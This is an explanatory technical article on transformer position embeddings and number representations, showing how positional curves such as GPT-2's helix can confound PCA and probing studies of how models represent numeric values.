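# Telling positional-encoding geometry from learned number structure in transformers

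## What are position embeddings and number representations?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of small units and turns each unit into a vector, a long list of numbers that the network then changes layer by layer. Position embeddings are vectors that mark where each unit stands in the sequence. Number representations are patterns in a model's vectors that vary with the quantity a written number stands for, so that the vector for "7" differs from the vector for "8" in some regular way. Position embeddings and the vectors for numbers both often fall along ordered curves, so researchers who plot the vectors for a sequence of increasing numbers can mistake a curve that comes from position for one that comes from quantity.

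### From text to vectors

The units, called tokens, are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or written numbers. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before it reaches the model. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) uses the example prompt "Hello my name is Adam" for GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The tokenizer turns this prompt into five tokens, one per word. People who run GPT-2 generally put a special start marker in front, which takes position 0, so "Hello" takes position 1 and "Adam" takes position 5. Sequence position always means this index, counted in tokens rather than words or characters.

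The model stores one learned vector, the token embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries. The word "my" has the same token embedding at position 2 as at position 900, so the embedding alone does not encode the word's position.

The embedding is the first entry in a running total. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds its result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token the residual stream. After $L$ layers it is

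$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{output}_l ,$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the vector that entered the first layer. Because layers only ever add, whatever goes in at the bottom stays in the sum unless some later layer adds a term that cancels it. A position signal in $x^{(0)}$ can therefore still be present many layers up, mixed with everything else at that token.

### Why attention needs a position signal

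Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, built it from three shorter vectors that the model computes at each token: a query, a key and a "value vector". (The last name is unlucky here, since it has nothing to do with the value of a number.) To update token $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token $j$, converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to mix the value vectors:

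$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors and softmax is the function that does the conversion into weights.

The indices $i$ and $j$ are only labels in this formula, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. The updated vector for "dog" is therefore the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" if nothing marks position, although the dog bites in one and is bitten in the other. Cirrincione (2026) proves in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* that, through any number of layers, reordering the input only reorders the output, so a model without position information cannot solve a task in which word order matters.

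The proof assumes that every token can draw on every other. GPT-style models break this assumption because a causal mask blocks each token from drawing on later ones. Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, showed that masked attention does not have the reordering property. Intuitively, the third token mixes three value vectors and the thirtieth mixes thirty, and that difference is a clue to position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) connects this to the fact that researchers have successfully trained causal transformers with no position signal. Most designers still add one, usually in one of the following forms.

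**Fixed sinusoidal embeddings.** Vaswani and colleagues add to each token embedding a vector of the same length that a formula computes from the position. For position $m$ and vector length $d$, its entries come in pairs,

$$\sin\!\left(m / 10000^{2i/d}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\!\left(m / 10000^{2i/d}\right),$$

with $i$ numbering the pairs. The first pair repeats about every 6 tokens and the slowest only after roughly 63,000. Training changes none of this.

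**Learned embeddings.** The vectors are parameters trained along with the rest of the network. GPT-2 has a table of 1,024 rows, one for each position a token can occupy, and adds the matching row to the token embedding. These rows trace a helix, a curve that turns in a circle while it advances along a line. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned embeddings and got nearly identical results. They kept the formula because it might extend to sequences longer than those in training, whereas a table has no row for a position past its end.

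**Rotary encoding** rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, and does so at every layer, as EleutherAI, a research group that helped to popularise the method, explains in its 2021 post *Rotary Embeddings*. It adds nothing to the token's vector. If the angle were 10 degrees per token, a query at position 7 would turn by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40. The 30-degree difference would be the same at positions 107 and 104, so the rotation makes the attention score depend on distance rather than on absolute position. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes rotary encoding as a core component of modern transformers.

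The choice of position encoding matters for studying numerals. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer for "7" is different at every position. In a rotary model, that vector is the same at every position, and positional information can enter the residual stream only through the layers' outputs.

### How a model takes in a written number

A numeral is the number as it appears in the text, and its value is the quantity it stands for. Tokenizers differ in how they split numerals. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), the early LLaMA models and PaLM give every digit its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a separate token for every numeral of one, two or three digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that the Qwen models also split numerals into digits, while newer Llama models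 and OpenAI's recent open models use tokens of up to three digits. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 819 single-token numerals between 0 and 999 for GPT-2, compared with all 1,000 for Llama 3.

"347" is one token in some models and the three tokens "3", "4", "7" in others, such as Gemma 2. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that the two kinds of model learn different tasks, since the first must produce a whole three-digit answer in one step and the second only has to produce the next digit. Longer numerals take several tokens in both kinds of model. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits them into groups of three from the left, so "12345" becomes "123" and "45".

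Single-token numerals are convenient for research on number values because each value has its own vector. When numbers are split into digit tokens, there is no stored vector for 347, so the model has to combine information from three tokens. Each digit's meaning then also depends on its position. The "3" in "347" stands for three hundred because two more digits follow it.

The model receives no direct information about how large a number is. The tokenizer treats "153" and "154" as two separate vocabulary items, and Dutulescu and colleagues stress that the model can learn their sizes only indirectly, from the contexts in which they occur. A claim that a model represents a value is therefore a claim about the result of training. The weaker version is that some property of the quantity, such as its size or last digit, can be computed from the vector by one rule that works across many numerals.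 The stronger version adds that the model uses this pattern, so altering it inside the network changes the answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the stronger claim for a generalised helix, which combines one linear direction with several circles of different periods.

### How researchers look for structure in vectors

Nobody can look at a cloud of points in 768 dimensions, so studies of both position and number rely on a few standard methods.

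Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For example, the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0), (2, 4, 0) and (3, 6, 0) have three coordinates each but vary only along (1, 2, 0), so the first direction PCA returns accounts for all of their variation. With real activations, researchers keep the first two or three directions and plot the points along them. PCA uses no labels, so these directions reflect whatever makes the vectors differ most. Researchers then colour the points by value, position or another property and look for order.

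A linear probe is a simple linear model trained on labeled vectors to predict a given property, then tested on vectors left out of training. Fu and colleagues trained probes to predict a number's remainder after division from its token embedding alone. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For GPT-2, the probe for the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit, scored 99.9, while the probe for division by 7 did no better than chance. GPT-2's embeddings therefore hold the last digit in a form that a linear model can extract.

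A Fourier spectrum measures how strongly a series of vectors repeats at each period. To compute it, Fu and colleagues put the $N$ number embeddings in order of value, starting from $e(0)$. In terms of waves, the method compares the series with a cosine and a sine of period $T$, and the strength at that period is

$$S(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left( \Big\lVert \sum_n \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)\, e(n) \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)\, e(n) \Big\rVert^2 \right),$$

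for every $T$ that fits a whole number of times into the series. For a single coordinate that runs +1, −1, +1, −1 as $n$ goes from 0 to 3, the strength is 4 at period 2 and zero at every other such period: the coordinate marks even and odd and nothing else. Number embeddings in trained models show peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, which fits a decimal writing system.

A peak can mislead, however. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe for the remainder after division by $T$ cannot work unless the spectrum has some strength at period $T$ or a whole fraction of it, but that the strength is no guarantee of success. Their demonstration gives each number from 0 to 999 a single coordinate,

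$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor ,$$

where the last term counts the complete tens in $n$. With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, numbers with the same last digit bunch together in ten separate groups, and a probe reads off the last digit almost perfectly. With $B = 31$ the groups slide through each other and the probe drops to about chance, while the peak at period 10 stays exactly as high as before. The spectrum registers that the ten groups have different averages, and it is blind to how much they overlap.

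The formula also works for any other order. For example, one can record vectors from a running model, arrange them by sequence position, and compute a spectrum over position.

### Six numerals in a row

Suppose a researcher gives GPT-2 the prompt "0 1 2 3 4 5", records the vector at each numeral, and runs PCA on the six vectors. The start marker takes position 0, so the numerals 0 to 5 take positions 1 to 6.

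| Numeral | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sequence position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Position equals value plus one throughout. At the entrance to the first layer, the vector for the numeral with value $n$ is

$$x_n = e(n) + p_{n+1},$$

the token embedding plus the position embedding. Say the plot shows six points in order along a smooth curve. That could happen because the token embeddings $e(0)$ to $e(5)$ lie along a curve and the position embeddings hardly vary over six neighbouring places. It could equally happen if the six token embeddings had no order at all, provided that they differed little and the position embeddings supplied the curve. A mixture of the two would also do.

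Colouring the points by value gives the same picture as colouring them by position, so it can't show which one the arrangement reflects. A probe trained to predict value from such lists might instead use position and subtract one, and it would score just as well on new lists of the same kind. A study has a position confound when value and sequence position vary together, so either could explain the result. The two need not increase at the same rate. If a tokenizer used a separate token for each space, the numeral $n$ would be at position $2n + 1$, and the points would still be in the same order.

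## What shape do position embeddings form?

Position embeddings can produce the curve in a plot of numerals only if the position vectors themselves lie on a curve. The formula for fixed sinusoidal embeddings guarantees that they do. Learned embeddings have to be inspected after training, and researchers who did so found different shapes in different models.

### Circles in the sinusoidal formula

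Take one sine-cosine pair from the formula of Vaswani and colleagues and write $\omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d}$ for its speed in radians per token. At position $m$ the pair is the point

$$(\sin \omega_i m,\; \cos \omega_i m).$$

The squares of a sine and a cosine of the same angle add up to 1, so this point always lies at distance 1 from the origin. Each further token turns it by the same angle $\omega_i$, and it completes a circle every $2\pi/\omega_i$ tokens. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 entries, which gives 256 such circles. Each circle is about 3.7% slower than the one before it, which takes the periods from $2\pi$ (about 6.3) tokens towards $10000 \cdot 2\pi$. (The last of the 256 stops a little short, at about 60,600.)

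Lu and Guo (2023), in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, compare the pairs to the hands of a clock. Here are two of the hands at a few positions, the fastest one and one that is ten times slower:

| Position | Pair with period 6.3 | Pair with period 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 1 | (0.84, 0.54) | (0.10, 1.00) |
| 2 | (0.91, −0.42) | (0.20, 0.98) |
| 3 | (0.14, −0.99) | (0.30, 0.96) |
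| 6 | (−0.28, 0.96) | (0.56, 0.83) |

On the fast circle, positions 0 and 1 are 0.96 apart, but position 6 is almost all the way round and only 0.28 from position 0. The slow circle separates positions 0 and 6 better (0.59 apart) but hardly separates positions 0 and 1 (0.10 apart). With 256 circles, no two positions in a text of ordinary length get the same vector.

Moving $k$ positions along the text turns each circle by a fixed angle. The addition formulas for sine and cosine give

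$$\begin{pmatrix}\sin\omega_i(m+k)\\ \cos\omega_i(m+k)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega_i k & \sin\omega_i k\\ -\sin\omega_i k & \cos\omega_i k\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sin\omega_i m\\ \cos\omega_i m\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix contains $k$ but not $m$, so the step from position 1 to position 3 is the same rotation as the step from 101 to 103. Vaswani and colleagues chose the formula because they hypothesised that a model would easily learn to attend by relative position if a fixed linear function turned the vector for any position into the vector for the position $k$ places later.

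The dot product of two position vectors has the same property. Since $\sin a \sin b + \cos a \cos b = \cos(a-b)$, adding up the pairs gives

$$p_m \cdot p_n = \sum_{i} \cos\big(\omega_i (m-n)\big),$$

which depends only on the distance between the two positions. With 512 entries the dot product is 256 at distance 0, about 249 at distance 1, about 174 at distance 10 and about 112 at distance 100, wherever in the text the two tokens stand. Attention multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before comparing them, so a trained model need not preserve this regularity, but it is there in the input.

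These vectors all have length 16 (the square root of 256), so they cannot keep moving along a straight line as a helix does. The exact shape is a curve that winds around many circles at once. Lu and Guo treat a helix as a limiting case. If the curve moves around one circle so slowly that the text covers only a short arc, that arc is nearly straight, and combining it with fast motion around another circle gives a helix.

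However, when Lu and Guo applied PCA to the formula's 128-entry vectors for the first 80 positions, the points traced an arch in the first two components, not a helix. The variance was spread across many components. The arch probably appears because 46 of the formula's 64 circles complete less than one turn over 80 positions.

Lu and Guo did find a helix deeper in the network. They trained a small four-layer translation model on about 52,000 pairs of Portuguese and English sentences. They then averaged the output vectors of the encoder, the half of the model that processes the Portuguese, at each position over 1,000 sentences. Averaging removes the effect of individual words and leaves what the vectors at each position have in common. The averages followed a helix, with only three dominant components. In the decoder, which produces the English, a helix appeared in the second layer, but the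 arch had returned by the end. This is one small model, so it shows only that layers can reshape a position signal. The shape at a network's input may therefore differ from the shape at layer 3.

### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 stores its 1,024 position vectors as weights, so reading them doesn't require running the model on any text. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia applied PCA to these vectors. In GPT-2 small, three principal components out of 768 explain about 90% of the variance, and in those three dimensions the points form a helix that runs from the first position to the last.

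In symbols, an ideal helix would be

$$p_m = c + r\cos(\omega m)\,u_1 + r\sin(\omega m)\,u_2 + h\,m\,u_3,$$

where $c$ is a fixed vector, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, $r$ is the radius and $h$ is the advance per token. Moving $k$ positions turns the point by $\omega k$ and pushes it $hk$ along the axis. The squared distance between two positions $k$ tokens apart is $2r^2(1-\cos\omega k) + h^2k^2$, which again does not depend on where in the text they stand. A learned helix therefore shares the most useful property of the sinusoidal formula, although nothing in GPT-2's design imposed it.

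The same equation explains some older observations. Each of the 768 entries of $p_m$ is a fixed mixture of the three helix coordinates, so an entry plotted against position looks roughly like a sine wave, possibly on a slope. Yedidia mentions an earlier Reddit post about such waves. Others had noticed that the cosine similarity between position vectors (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) rises and falls with the distance between positions. Wang and Chen (2020) had published heatmaps of these similarities three years earlier in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, and the GPT-2 heatmap showed a clear periodic pattern.

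Yedidia compared nine GPT-2 models, four trained by OpenAI and five by Stanford researchers. The position embeddings form a clear helix in eight of them. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the OpenAI models, they are only slightly helix-like, and Yedidia had no explanation for this. Three dimensions capture more of the variance in OpenAI's models than in Stanford's, and the Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops. Stanford trained on OpenWebText, a public dataset, and OpenAI on a private one. Yedidia knew of no other differences between the two groups and did not claim that this one was the cause. The comparison shows that the architecture alone does not determine the number of turns, so it would be a mistake to use the period of one GPT-2 model's helix to correct the numeral vectors of another.

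Another analysis, *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, found a helix in a much smaller network with only two attention layers. The dot product between two position vectors first falls with distance and then oscillates, as expected for points going around a circle.

### The ends of the curve

Both analyses found that the first and last positions don't fit the shape. Yedidia leaves position 0 out of every plot because it is always an outlier. Position 1023 is also an outlier.

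Position 0 may be an outlier because it usually holds the start marker, or because it is the only position where a token cannot draw on any earlier one. The analysis of the two-layer model mentions both explanations and does not decide between them. *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) gives a sharper argument for BERT-style models, where the first and last of the 512 positions are also outliers. Those models always have the same special token at position 0, so training only ever uses the sum of that token's embedding and the position's embedding. Adding any vector to one and subtracting it from the other would not change what the model computes, so the position vector on its own is largely arbitrary.

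This argument can't explain position 1023 in GPT-2, because any token can appear there. In the two-layer model, the vector for position 1023 sits near the centre of the PCA plot, and the post's guess is that its value matters less than those of other positions because it is the last. No later token can attend to that position. If training also scored no prediction there, its vector would have had no effect on the training loss. Yedidia reports not understanding the outlier.

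The irregularity at the start extends well past position 0. In OpenAI's models, the early end of the helix frays. Yedidia suspected that the earliest vectors use different directions from the rest, and to check, dropped the first 100 positions and reran PCA on the remaining 924. The fraying disappeared, and three dimensions explained substantially more of the variance. Dropping the same positions made very little difference in the Stanford models.

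Yedidia also ran PCA on the first 100 positions alone and found that OpenAI's models space the earliest positions further apart than later ones. PCA picks new directions for each set of vectors, so these plots aren't an enlarged view of the beginning of the helix. Yedidia didn't interpret the Stanford plots because they were too confusing.

The lengths of the vectors change in the same region. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found only moderate variation in length after the first 100 positions. The early vectors are also longer in the two-layer model, and the lengths then stabilize. If the lengths stay nearly constant, the curve can advance only a limited distance along its axis, so "helix" describes even the more regular part only approximately.

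The first 100 positions matter most for research on numerals, because a short list of numerals or a short arithmetic prompt lies entirely within them. OpenAI's helix is irregular there. The position vectors are also further apart than elsewhere, so they can affect a plot more, but the curve they contribute may not look like the clean helix in plots of all 1,024 positions. So even if six numerals don't form a helix, their order may still come from position.

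### How common the helix is

Learned position embeddings often form a helix, but not always. The clearest cases are all GPT-2 models or their small relatives, and other model families deviate from the helix in different ways.

BERT is a model that Google released in 2018. It draws on the words both before and after each token, and its training task is to fill in hidden words. ALBERT is a more compact version of it. Wennberg and Henter ran PCA on the position vectors of four BERT and eight ALBERT models, and on the sinusoidal formula for reference. These are some of their results:

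| Position embeddings | Variance in first 3 components | Variance in first 10 | Components needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal formula | 28% | 52% | 10 |
| albert-base-v2 | 44% | 100% | 4 |
| albert-xxlarge-v2 | 29% | 72% | 6 |
| bert-base-uncased | 25% | 62% | 8 |
| bert-large-cased | 27% | 65% | 7 |

In all twelve models, the position vectors occupy few dimensions compared with the token embeddings, where half of the variance is spread over between 27 and 238 components. The highest share of position-vector variance in three dimensions for any model in the study is 50%, for the first version of the base ALBERT model, which is far below GPT-2 small's 90%.

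The vectors still form regular curves. In the ALBERT v2 models that Wennberg and Henter plot, the leading components oscillate smoothly with position and come in pairs with similar periods, like the sine and cosine of one angle. A Fourier analysis of albert-base-v2 shows peaks at 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. In the first two components, the points go almost once around a circle. The vectors therefore trace a handful of circles at different speeds, which is closer to the sinusoidal formula than to one helix with a dominant axis. But ALBERT has far fewer circles than the formula, and its main periods are much shorter than the formula's longest ones.

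The circles' speeds affect how position can be confused with number values, because different circles dominate at different lengths of text. Over six neighbouring tokens, the slowest of albert-base-v2's four circles turns by less than 4 degrees and contributes almost a straight line, while the fastest turns by about 172 degrees, nearly half a circle. The fastest circle has a period of about 10.4 tokens, which is close to 10. If someone gave the model a hundred single-token numerals in ascending order with nothing between them, this circle would make about 9.6 turns along the list. Of the periods that fit a whole number of times into 100, the closest match is 10. Position alone would therefore produce a peak at period 10 in a Fourier spectrum of the vectors entering the first layer, where one would also expect a peak from the last decimal digit.

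Wang and Chen had found that BERT's position vectors encode position less precisely than those of other models. They trained a linear regression to recover the position from the vector, over 512 positions, and measured the average error on vectors left out of training. The error was 34 positions for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT with larger batches and other changes), 1 for GPT-2, and 0 for the sinusoidal formula. In BERT's heatmap, neighbouring positions resemble each other, but no interpretable pattern appears over long distances. The heatmap also has a visible break at position 128. Google first trained BERT on texts of 128 tokens and later extended them to 512, and the later positions did not fully take on the pattern of the earlier ones. Wang and Chen suspect that a model that uses words on both sides can fill in most gaps from nearby context, so it has little need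 for precise positions.

A linear model can predict position from GPT-2's position embeddings to within about one token. This is a problem for probing number values, because a probe trained on ascending lists of numerals could use this position signal, which is available from the first layer on.

The dot product of two sinusoidal position vectors, $p_m \cdot p_n$, depends only on $m-n$, so each row of the table of dot products is an exact copy of the row above it, shifted by one position. Wennberg and Henter nonetheless cite Wang and Chen's heatmaps as a sign that sinusoidal vectors lack this pattern and learned ones have it. The two kinds of vectors actually differ in how the dot product changes with distance, and a gradual change can be hard to see in a heatmap.

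In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) make the widest comparison of GPT-style models. They used cosine similarity between positions instead of PCA, and found a smooth periodic pattern in GPT-2 at all sizes. In OPT, a family trained on general text, only the 350-million-parameter model resembles GPT-2. The 125-million model and those with 1.3 billion or more parameters lack the periodic structure. In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the smaller models are periodic, but in the 6.7-billion-parameter model the similarity tends towards a plain decline with distance.

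GPT-2 XL has the weakest helix in Yedidia's comparison, but the smallest OPT model lacks the pattern too, so model size alone doesn't seem to explain a weak or missing helix. Training data seems to play a part, since models with the same architecture can have quite different position curves. CodeParrot, which has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code, has periodic similarities at 110 million parameters that differ from those of the similar-sized GPT-2, and its larger version differs again. Luo and Love trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 on neuroscience articles, with the text running forward, backward or in scrambled order. In these copies, similarity falls weakly over roughly the first 450 tokens of distance, dips below zero and returns to zero. Neither the original GPT-2 nor an untrained network shows this pattern.

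Cosine similarity reveals less about the shape of position embeddings than PCA does. The sinusoidal vectors consist entirely of circles, yet Luo and Love's plot of them shows mainly a decline with distance, because circles with many different periods largely cancel each other's oscillations. A declining curve for the largest OPT and Galactica models therefore rules out a single dominant period like GPT-2's, but not several weaker ones. A smooth decline is still a position signal in a numeral experiment, because neighbours in the list have similar vectors and distant ones have different vectors. PCA of such vectors can easily give an ordered arc.

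### Rotary models have no position vectors to plot

Mistral, Pythia and most other recent language models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to a token's vector, so they have no position embeddings whose shape can be examined directly. Wennberg and Henter left rotary encoding out of their study for this reason.

A commenter on *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* posted graphs of the "positional embeddings" of GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M, and noted that three dimensions explain almost everything in GPT-2, while the other two models seem to use all of their dimensions. Another reader pointed out that Mistral and Pythia use rotary encoding and have no position embedding matrix. The commenter agreed and said the graphs were probably of the rotary embeddings.

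If so, the graphs show the sines and cosines of the rotation angles, which come from a formula and don't change during training. These values are much like those that make up the sinusoidal vectors, whose variance spreads over many components for the same reason. The graphs are not evidence that Mistral or Pythia learned a more complicated position curve than GPT-2 did, nor are they evidence for or against a helix in these models' activations.

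A rotary model has no stored table of position embeddings like GPT-2's, so studying position requires running the model and examining its residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It feeds each model 32 sequences, each with a start marker followed by 127 random tokens, and averages the residual stream at each position on entry to the middle layer. Because the tokens are random, only position varies systematically. The averages estimate how activations vary with position at that depth, and a different layer could give a different curve.

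Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, applied a similar method to both kinds of model. They ran GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, a rotary model, on passages from old books, averaged the activations of the middle layers at each position, and plotted every pair of the first six PCA dimensions. For GPT-2 all fifteen plots show a clear pattern along the sequence, so the position curve survives deep into the network, and it extends beyond three dimensions. (The study names GPT-2 Large as its model but counts only twelve blocks of layers, which is the number in GPT-2 small, so it isn't certain which size the plots show.)

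In LLaMa-7B, by contrast, plots of the leading dimensions show the first positions as a long tail that runs into a dense cloud of later positions. Plots of the last few dimensions show only a cloud. Ning and colleagues say they can't tell from this whether rotary encoding produces the tail. It could also come from attention averaging over more and more earlier tokens, which would make the vectors more alike as the text goes on. Either way, the positions that spread out in order are the early ones, which a short list of numerals also occupies.

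## Why do ordered quantities so often look like a helix?

A helix or an arch in a PCA plot is good evidence that some variable puts the vectors in order, but it doesn't show which variable, because many unrelated quantities give the same shapes. Researchers have plotted similar curves for genes sampled across a region, for the weights of a network during training and for the dates of the year. These shapes are common partly because PCA turns almost any smooth ordering into waves, even if the data contain none. Bending a long range of values into a coil also lets a model fit many distinguishable points into few dimensions.

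### Waves from distances alone

PCA needs surprisingly little information. Once the average vector has been subtracted, the layout of a PCA plot depends only on the dot products between the vectors. Put these in a table with entries $G_{jk} = x_j \cdot x_k$. A list of numbers $v_0, \dots, v_{n-1}$, one per item, gives the items' coordinates along a principal component (up to an overall scale) if multiplying the table by the list returns the same list times a constant:

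$$\sum_k G_{jk}\, v_k = \lambda\, v_j .$$

The constant $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along that component, so the list with the largest $\lambda$ is the first component.

Now place $n$ items at equal steps around a ring, and suppose that the dot product of two items depends only on how many steps apart they are, so that $G_{jk} = g(j-k)$. As a candidate for $v$, take a cosine wave that completes $m$ cycles around the ring. Writing $s$ for $j-k$ and using the formula for the cosine of a difference,

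$$\sum_k g(j-k)\cos\frac{2\pi m k}{n} = \cos\frac{2\pi m j}{n}\sum_s g(s)\cos\frac{2\pi m s}{n} + \sin\frac{2\pi m j}{n}\sum_s g(s)\sin\frac{2\pi m s}{n}.$$

Two items are as similar $s$ steps one way as $s$ steps the other way, so $g(s) = g(-s)$. The terms of the last sum therefore cancel, and what remains is the original cosine wave times

$$\lambda_m = \sum_s g(s)\cos\frac{2\pi m s}{n}.$$

The sine wave with $m$ cycles passes the same test with the same $\lambda_m$. For items on a ring, the components therefore come in pairs with equal variance, and plotting the two components of a pair against each other gives a circle. If similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the slow waves have the largest $\lambda_m$, and the first two components place the items in order once around a circle.

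For example, take six vectors of six entries each. The first has ones in entries 1 and 2, the second in entries 2 and 3, and so on until the sixth, which has ones in entries 6 and 1. All other entries are zero. Each vector overlaps only with its two neighbours. PCA puts 75% of the variance in the first pair of components, where the six points form a regular hexagon even though the vectors weren't built from circular coordinates. The other 25% goes to a second pair, where the points go around twice.

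The derivation uses nothing about the items except the function $g$, so they could be months, musical notes or positions in a text. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) finds the same connection between principal components and Fourier waves in physical systems that lie on a regular lattice and behave the same way everywhere.

### Orders with two ends

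Positions in a text have a beginning and an end, and so does any range of numbers in an experiment. Items near an end have close neighbours on one side only, so the ring result no longer holds exactly. Population geneticists have the same problem when they sample a species along a line. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, studied what PCA does to such samples. If similarity depends only on distance, as Novembre and Stephens explain in their supplement, waves are still close approximations to the components when there are many items. In the well-studied case where similarity decays exponentially with distance, the components are approximately

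$$v_j = \cos\frac{\pi m (j + \tfrac12)}{n}, \qquad j = 0, \dots, n-1.$$

These waves grow by half a cycle at a time instead of a whole one, and each comes alone rather than in a pair. For six items, the first three are:

| Item | Half a cycle ($m=1$) | One cycle ($m=2$) | One and a half cycles ($m=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 0.26 | −0.87 | −0.71 |
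| 3 | −0.26 | −0.87 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | −0.97 | 0.87 | −0.71 |

The first column is a slope, the second is a U and the third is roughly an S on its side. Plotting the first two columns against each other gives an arch, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ is a parabola in $\cos\theta$. Lu and Guo's arch for the sinusoidal position vectors has this form.

Adding the S makes the curve twist. With many items, the points circle in the plane of the U and the S as they advance along the slope, completing a little more than one turn by the far end. So the first three components of an ordinary smooth sequence already look like a short piece of a helix.

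The first three components trace several turns only if similarity is smooth and also falls with distance and then rises again, so that a faster wave gets a large $\lambda$. GPT-2's position vectors have this property. The number of turns therefore gives some information about how similarity changes with distance, but it doesn't identify the variable.

### Genes, random walks and phantom oscillations

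Geneticists have misread such waves before. In the 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to human gene frequencies and drew each component as a map of a continent. They interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of specific migrations. Novembre and Stephens found that PCA produces similar patterns whenever genetic similarity declines with distance, so the maps can be explained without a particular migration.

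They checked this with simulated populations on a square grid that exchanged migrants at a constant rate, with no expansions or invasions. In all ten independent runs, the first component was a gradient across the grid, and the second was a gradient perpendicular to it. The third was typically saddle-shaped, and the fourth was typically a mound or a bowl. In about 10 of the 45 pairs of runs, the maps of the first two components were roughly the same, although the runs shared no history.

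Another simulation used 50 individuals from a line of 100 populations. A standard significance test found 12 significant components in their genes, although location along the line was the only source of structure. Likewise, the number of significant components in a set of numeral vectors does not show how many properties the model tracks.

The supplement also covers a real species, the greenish warbler, whose range forms a ring around the Tibetan Plateau. The two ends of the range overlap in Siberia, but birds from the two ends don't interbreed, so genetically the range behaves like a line. PCA gave the arch of an open-ended order, with the first component following location along the range and the second following distance from its middle. The third had no clear relation to geography. With limited data, noise usually hides the later waves. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects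 of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) later introduced a version of PCA that models the similarity between neighbouring samples and corrects for the periodic shapes.

The data need not have any stable shape at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that starts at the origin and takes independent steps in random directions. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to each other. The squared distance between two moments then grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, whether they come early or late. The coordinates along component $m$ follow the half-cycle waves above, and that component's share of the variance is

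$$\rho_m = \frac{6}{\pi^2 m^2}.$$

The variance falls as $1/m^2$, and the sum of $1/m^2$ over all components is $\pi^2/6$, so component $m$ explains a share of $6/(\pi^2 m^2)$. The first three shares are 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8%, or about 83% together. (The paper gives roughly 80% for the first two, but its formula gives 76%.) A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

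The concentration is even stronger for short walks. With six points, the share of component $m$ is proportional to $1/(2 - 2\cos(\pi m/6))$, so the first three components hold 64%, 17% and 9% of the variance, or about 90% in total, and the points form an arch. GPT-2 small's position vectors also have about 90% of their variance in three components. That is informative for 1,024 vectors, but it means very little for six points because they can span at most five dimensions.

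Suppose that each extra token in the prompt "0 1 2 3 4 5" pushed the residual stream a little way in a direction unrelated to the earlier pushes, and that the pushes accumulated. PCA of the six numerals would then give an ordered arch even if the model had no position embeddings and no representation of value. Whether real models behave like this is an empirical question, but the arch alone can't rule it out.

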